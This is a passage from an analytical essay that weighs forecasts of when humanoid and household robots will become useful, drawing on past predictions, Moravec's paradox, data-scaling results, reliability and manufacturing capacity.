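Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, later called Optimus, in August 2021 and said a prototype would probably be ready the next year. Tesla met that target in autumn 2022, when it showed a prototype walking on stage.

Tesla's later targets were about useful work. In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids in low production for its own factories in 2025, and hopefully in high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said that Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 that year, and that he expected several thousand. A year later he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing material work in Tesla's factories. Tesla had therefore missed its 2025 target for useful robots. The 2026 target runs out at the end of this month. In late 2025 Metaculus forecasters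 did not expect consumer sales until 2029.

Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. With roughly 130 million households, that would take about 13 million robots, nearly four times as many as Metaculus forecasters expect to be sold worldwide for domestic work before 2031. Brooks admits that he did not foresee SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket going from 46 launches to 582 in eight years, which he puts at 38% growth a year. At that rate, the 20,000 or so humanoids installed in 2025 would grow to only about 100,000 by 2030.

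At a humanoid conference in late 2025, one founder after another tried to lower expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Brooks quotes. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made a more useful prediction in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His median date for robots that can run a household autonomously was 2030. The prediction is about capability, and Levine builds the models, though he also has a company to promote. Because 2030 is a median, an arrival in 2032 would not show that he was badly calibrated, but it would be hard to reconcile with Brooks's prediction about hands. If no such robots exist by 2036, Levine's median will have been at least six years too early.

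### How much to discount the next date

Muehlhauser (2016) examined a common view that AI has been over-hyped so often that current forecasts are probably over-optimistic too. The record above seems to support this view, but it is a selected sample that includes Simon's sentence, which writers repeat because it was so wrong.

The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) reprints Isaac Asimov's 1964 prediction that robots would be "neither common nor very good in 2014". He thought that a World's Fair that year might exhibit a large, clumsy, slow robot housemaid, which fairly describes the research robots of 2014. Scientific American (2014) also credited him with anticipating household robots that do a single job. The RAND experts erred in both directions. Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, points out that they expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, about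 80 years later than it did.

Scoring every forecast on a list avoids the bias of checking only the memorable ones. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, describes a 2002 exercise in which eight experts independently graded all 100 items on an old list of forecasts for the year 2000. For robots, the nearest equivalent is the 2016 survey of AI researchers, which chose its tasks before anyone knew how the forecasts would turn out. The table compares the survey's physical tasks with the famous predictions. The last column divides the years taken so far by the years the forecaster allowed, so 2 means the wait was twice as long as predicted.

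| Prediction | Years allowed | Years taken, to December 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: any human work | 20 | Over 61 | Over 3 |
| RAND: robots in wide household use | 15–26 | Over 62 | Over 2.3 |
| Moravec: general-purpose robots for simple chores | 11 | Over 27 | Over 2.4 |
| 2016 survey: laundry | 5.6 | 9 or more | 1.6 or more |
| 2016 survey: any Lego set | 8.4 | Over 10 | Over 1.2 |
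| 2016 survey: 5 km race | 11.8 | Under 10 | About 0.8 |

The famous predictions were off by much larger factors than the survey's forecasts, partly because of selection and partly because the older forecasts have had longer to go wrong. Adjusting today's forecasts by the factors Simon and Moravec were off by would therefore discount them too heavily.

The causes of past failures may no longer apply. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts how Unimate, an early industrial robot, opened and poured a can of beer on US television in the 1960s. US manufacturers still held back from buying robots, because labour was plentiful and the robots were costly and unproven. Investors now put very large sums into humanoids, and robots use data to learn skills that engineers once tried to work out with geometry.

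Brooks's own record shows how the argument from past misses can fail, because a long list of overrated demonstrations led him to dismiss one that mattered. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*, he said of ChatGPT in January 2023 that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo", as they had many times before. He expected the novelty of large language models to wear off. A year later he scored them as the "next big thing" he had predicted in 2018 without knowing what it would be.

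However, anyone could try ChatGPT on their own problems, which was not true of most of the robot demonstrations in this history. Fredkin's arm, Unimate's beer pouring, the delivery film and the walking Optimus each showed that a machine could do something once, in conditions its makers had chosen. Observers then predicted when a product would arrive as if most of the work were finished. This mistake has recurred for sixty years, through several changes of method, so forecasts based on such demonstrations deserve the most skepticism.

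The survey's two handling tasks suggest that capabilities take about one and a half times as long to arrive as predicted. Two tasks are very little evidence, and the true factor could easily be 1 or 3. Multiplying Levine's five years by 1.5 gives early 2033, close to the Metaculus median of August 2032 for a household robot. The Metaculus forecasters presumably know about the earlier failures, so adjusting their date in the same way would probably count those failures twice.

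The dates companies give for useful work or mass adoption deserve more skepticism, and how much more should depend on the evidence behind them. A date based on a video deserves very little weight. Repeated success in homes the robot has never seen, such as the robot company Sunday's 99.1% success rate at folding clothes, is a much better reason to believe a date, at least for that chore.

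## What Moravec's paradox implies for the dates

Hans Moravec stated his paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage that *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes, he wrote that computers can fairly easily handle tasks such as intelligence tests and draughts, but that a one-year-old's perception and movement are very hard, if not impossible, to reproduce.

People use Moravec's paradox to make three claims. The first is that AI mastered chess before robots could reliably pick up the pieces. The second is that evolution explains this order. Moravec thought the brain holds a billion years of experience in sensing and moving, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The third is a prediction that machines will take over manual work late, after most desk work. Only the prediction helps with forecasting a date, and it could be wrong even if the first claim is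 true.

### How Erdil ranks tasks

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, developed the evolutionary explanation into a way of ranking tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). The argument starts with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes can't specify the strength of every connection. Evolution must instead have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest in their lifetime.

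Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI models already use at least as much computing and far more data. Since people still do many things better, he infers that the brain has better learning algorithms for those things.

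Evolution had the best chance to refine the algorithm for a skill if the skill is very old and matters a great deal for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gained little by communicating well with others that did it badly. Research is too recent to meet the first condition. Erdil expects AI to automate a task sooner if evolution has worked on it less, and if AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He suggests comparing the median person with the best people after equal training, with a wider gap as a rough sign that evolution has done less work on the skill. Some mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others, so AI should automate mathematics early.

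His early group also includes software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. The order has held up so far, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem less than two years after he published it.

Moravec's paradox suggests the order in which machines will gain abilities, but not the dates. To estimate a date for human-level AI, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, used a separate calculation. He assumed that finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take some amount of computing between what researchers had already used and 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit for evolution. Treating each factor of ten in that range as equally likely, he got about a 20% chance by 2030, halved it for uncertainty, and then argued that the true chance was higher. The range spans at least fifteen factors of ten, so this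 method can hardly distinguish arrival in 2030 from arrival in 2045.

He also gives a good reason not to extend today's robot success rates in a straight line. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Extrapolating from it would not have predicted today's chatbots, so a low score on household tasks doesn't show that success is decades away.

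### The case against the paradox

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard people and machines find it. Researchers tend to discuss only the tasks that interest them. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices, get little attention. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox look like a law.

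This is a good objection to the description as a general rule. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which ranks tasks by evolutionary history and available data rather than by how hard people find them. But Erdil chose his criteria after chatbots had arrived, so the fact that they fit the past is weak evidence for them.

Computer vision is harder for the evolutionary explanation to account for. Sight is as old and useful as movement, and people once cited it as an example of the paradox, but deep learning suddenly improved computer vision around 2012. The essay's author concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that it is false comfort to think manual jobs are safe. This is a sound warning against relying on late dates, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is close. Erdil's theory can explain the progress in vision because the web supplied millions of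 photographs to learn from. If that explanation is right, enough data can outweigh a very long evolutionary head start.

The essay is weaker on AI's ability to reason. Its author calls scientific research "very much unsolved" for AI, which the Navier–Stokes proof contradicts, at least for mathematics. However, the author also suggests that AI learns best where something can check its answers. A computer can check a proof, while checking whether a robot has wired a socket safely is slower and more expensive.

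### Why running came before folding

A humanoid ran at record pace about two years earlier than surveyed researchers expected, while folding came late. A forecaster relying on evolutionary age would have predicted the reverse, because animals were running hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, which should make running harder to copy.

A better explanation is that robots can practise running in simulation. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he observes that simulated training works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Simulating running mainly requires a good model of the robot's body and of its feet meeting the ground. Simulating a hand requires modelling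 contacts that keep changing, objects that bend slightly, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

Goldberg gives an example in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*. If someone pushes a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns away from the finger. How it turns depends on tiny, unseen points of contact underneath, so no model can predict the movement exactly. People compensate by curling their fingers around the pencil so that it can't slip away. A robot has to learn similar techniques, and they are hard to learn in a simulator that gets friction wrong.

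Running also tolerates small errors. A foot that lands a centimetre off target usually still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct for it, whereas a key that is a centimetre off won't enter the lock. Folding requires less precision than using a key. Benjie Holson, the roboticist behind the "robot Olympics", estimated in a passage quoted by Brooks that robots are precise to within 1–3 cm, which is enough for towels and T-shirts. Folding is difficult because a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block rests on one of six sides, and because cloth is hard to simulate.

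Navigation avoids most of these problems, because a robot crossing a room is trying not to touch anything except the floor.

Goldberg also points to the number of movements a robot has to control. An object in space can move in six independent ways and a hand in about twenty, whereas language is a single string of words. This difference may help explain why chatbots came before robot hands, but it can't explain why running came before folding, since a running humanoid also has to coordinate twenty or more joints.

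A robot's ability to run or dance is therefore poor evidence about when robots will cook or repair things. A simulator that modelled contact accurately would be a much better reason to forecast earlier dates for those tasks.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Without such a simulator, robots have to learn handling mostly from real examples, which are scarce. Goldberg compares the amounts available. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough check on text alone gives a similar figure. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) puts the training data for Meta's Llama model at 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, without sleep, the calculation is:

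15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes, or about 86,000 years

The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long. He uses the figure to argue that companies should combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can do useful work now while collecting data. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years of sorting parcels. He has a stake in that approach, but the example shows that the collection rate can rise.

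The amount of training data has risen a great deal since. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a robot foundation model trained on 270,000 hours of handling data, or about 31 years. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and by April 2026 it had over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. These figures aren't directly comparable with Goldberg's, because the data came from devices worn by people and contain no robot motor commands. Even if every hour counted toward Goldberg's total, reaching it would take almost 1,700 years at a steady 10,000 hours a week, or about eleven years if the dataset doubled every year.

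Robots may also need far less data than chatbots. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to a shortage of data and argues that practice on many tasks makes each new one easier to learn. The company reached its 52% average on Holson's tasks with under nine hours of new data for most of them. A vision-language model without the earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks.

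Published scaling results show that more data helps. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that robot dexterity improved steadily as training on first-person video of people grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that adding human data to robot data helped only once the training data reached 1,000 hours. Both results support Generalist's decision to collect data from people.

The rate at which the gains shrink is less clear. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's score rose from 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 after a million. The distance from a perfect score followed a power law, and these two results imply that ten times the data removes about a fifth of the remaining distance. On that curve, reaching 0.9 would take more than a million times as much data as reaching 0.58, so most of the improvement would have to come from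 better algorithms.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports more encouraging results for tasks outside the training data. Success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. If the recent pace continued, at about 22 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, 90% success would take around 4 million hours. At the average pace over the whole range, it would take around 75 million. A company collecting 10,000 hours a week would need about eight years to collect the first amount and about 145 to collect the second. The study did not give its models equal computing power, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. Forecasters who derive a date from a scaling curve should say which pace they are assuming.

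### Hands and touch

Brooks thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, so more of it won't help. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first prepared the data in ways that reflect how people hear, see and write. Speech recognisers, for example, usually start from sound divided into frequency bands, using methods derived from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

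A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure have chosen to train their robots on video, which does not record touch.

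But she did light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds would be slower than a person but within the limit for Manifold's household robot, which is allowed five times the human average. However, she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, neither of which a robot has.

The best reply to Brooks comes from Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI. Brooks had cited Holson's 15 tasks as evidence of how far robots had to go, and within months a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of them. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers and the object deforming, which lets the model judge force. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years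 away, and he now thinks they are at least six years away.

Cameras can't guide a robot's hand when the view is blocked. Brooks gives the example of finding something in a bag by feel, and Holson agrees that nobody yet knows how robots will manage such tasks without touch. Electricians working inside walls also can't see what they're handling, so a lack of touch could delay the automation of house wiring much more than that of laundry.

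Some failures also come from the shape of the robot's hand, and more video won't fix them. When Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the tasks still unclaimed from the first included hanging a dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool and using a key with one hand. Physical Intelligence reported that its gripper was too wide for the shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided.

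### Twenty steps in a row

Holson considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacles. The table extends the example of a twenty-step recipe to other success rates. In the last column, the robot may retry each failed step once.

| Success at each step | Finishes without retries | Finishes with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

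Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles a robot's chance of finishing the task. Letting a robot with the 95% rate retry failed steps helps even more, but only if it notices each failure and can undo it, as it can with a dropped sock but not a broken egg. If half its failures are irreversible, it finishes only about 59% of the time, even with retries.

Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model is more reliable than its predecessor and better at recovering from mistakes. GEN-1 averaged 99% success on tasks where the earlier model averaged 64%, and it could put down a badly held washer and grasp it again. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about 3.5% of the time under those conditions. It did not reach 99% on other tasks the company tried.

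Self-driving cars show how long the last few percentage points of reliability can take. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalled in Asterisk that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A similar 15-year delay after the household demonstrations of 2025 would last until 2040.

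The time self-driving took to get from demonstration to product is probably too pessimistic a guide for many chores, because a small driving error can kill someone. Goldberg notes that parcel companies, by contrast, can tolerate dropping about 1% of packages. Laundry folding should therefore become a product faster than self-driving did, while surgery and infant care could take at least as long.

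### Brains, bodies and factories

AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem might also speed up the development of capable robots. How much it could help depends on whether robots are limited mainly by their AI or their hardware. Lee debated this in Asterisk with Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR. They forecast when AI could sustain and expand itself without people, which would require machines to do mining, construction and repairs. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20.

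Cotra leans towards brains as the main limit, while Lee emphasises hands, energy use, durability and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days.

Remote control can partly test whether a robot's body or its software is the limit. If a person steering the robot can make it do a chore, its body is good enough for that chore and the software is the limit. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from people steering them, so their bodies were good enough to use a key and spread peanut butter. This supports Cotra's view for many household tasks, but a few hours of steering is weak evidence of whether a robot will last for years.

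AI systems that do research could probably help most with software, including the learning algorithms that Erdil thinks give the brain its advantage. They could also design better hands and simulators, but someone would still have to build the hands and run them for months to see which parts wear out. Better AI should therefore bring forward the first demonstrations more than the date when reliable robots go on sale.

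Factories would then limit how quickly robots spread. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let small motors move heavy limbs. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, which caps production at around 500,000 humanoids a year. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

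Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became capable of most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. They assume people run the expansion, so advanced AI or robots that build robots could speed it up.

Even the top of the plausible range would fall short of the roughly 13 million robots needed to meet one company head's forecast for American households in 2030. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, manufacturers would make about 7.5 million robots in those three years for all the world's homes and workplaces combined.
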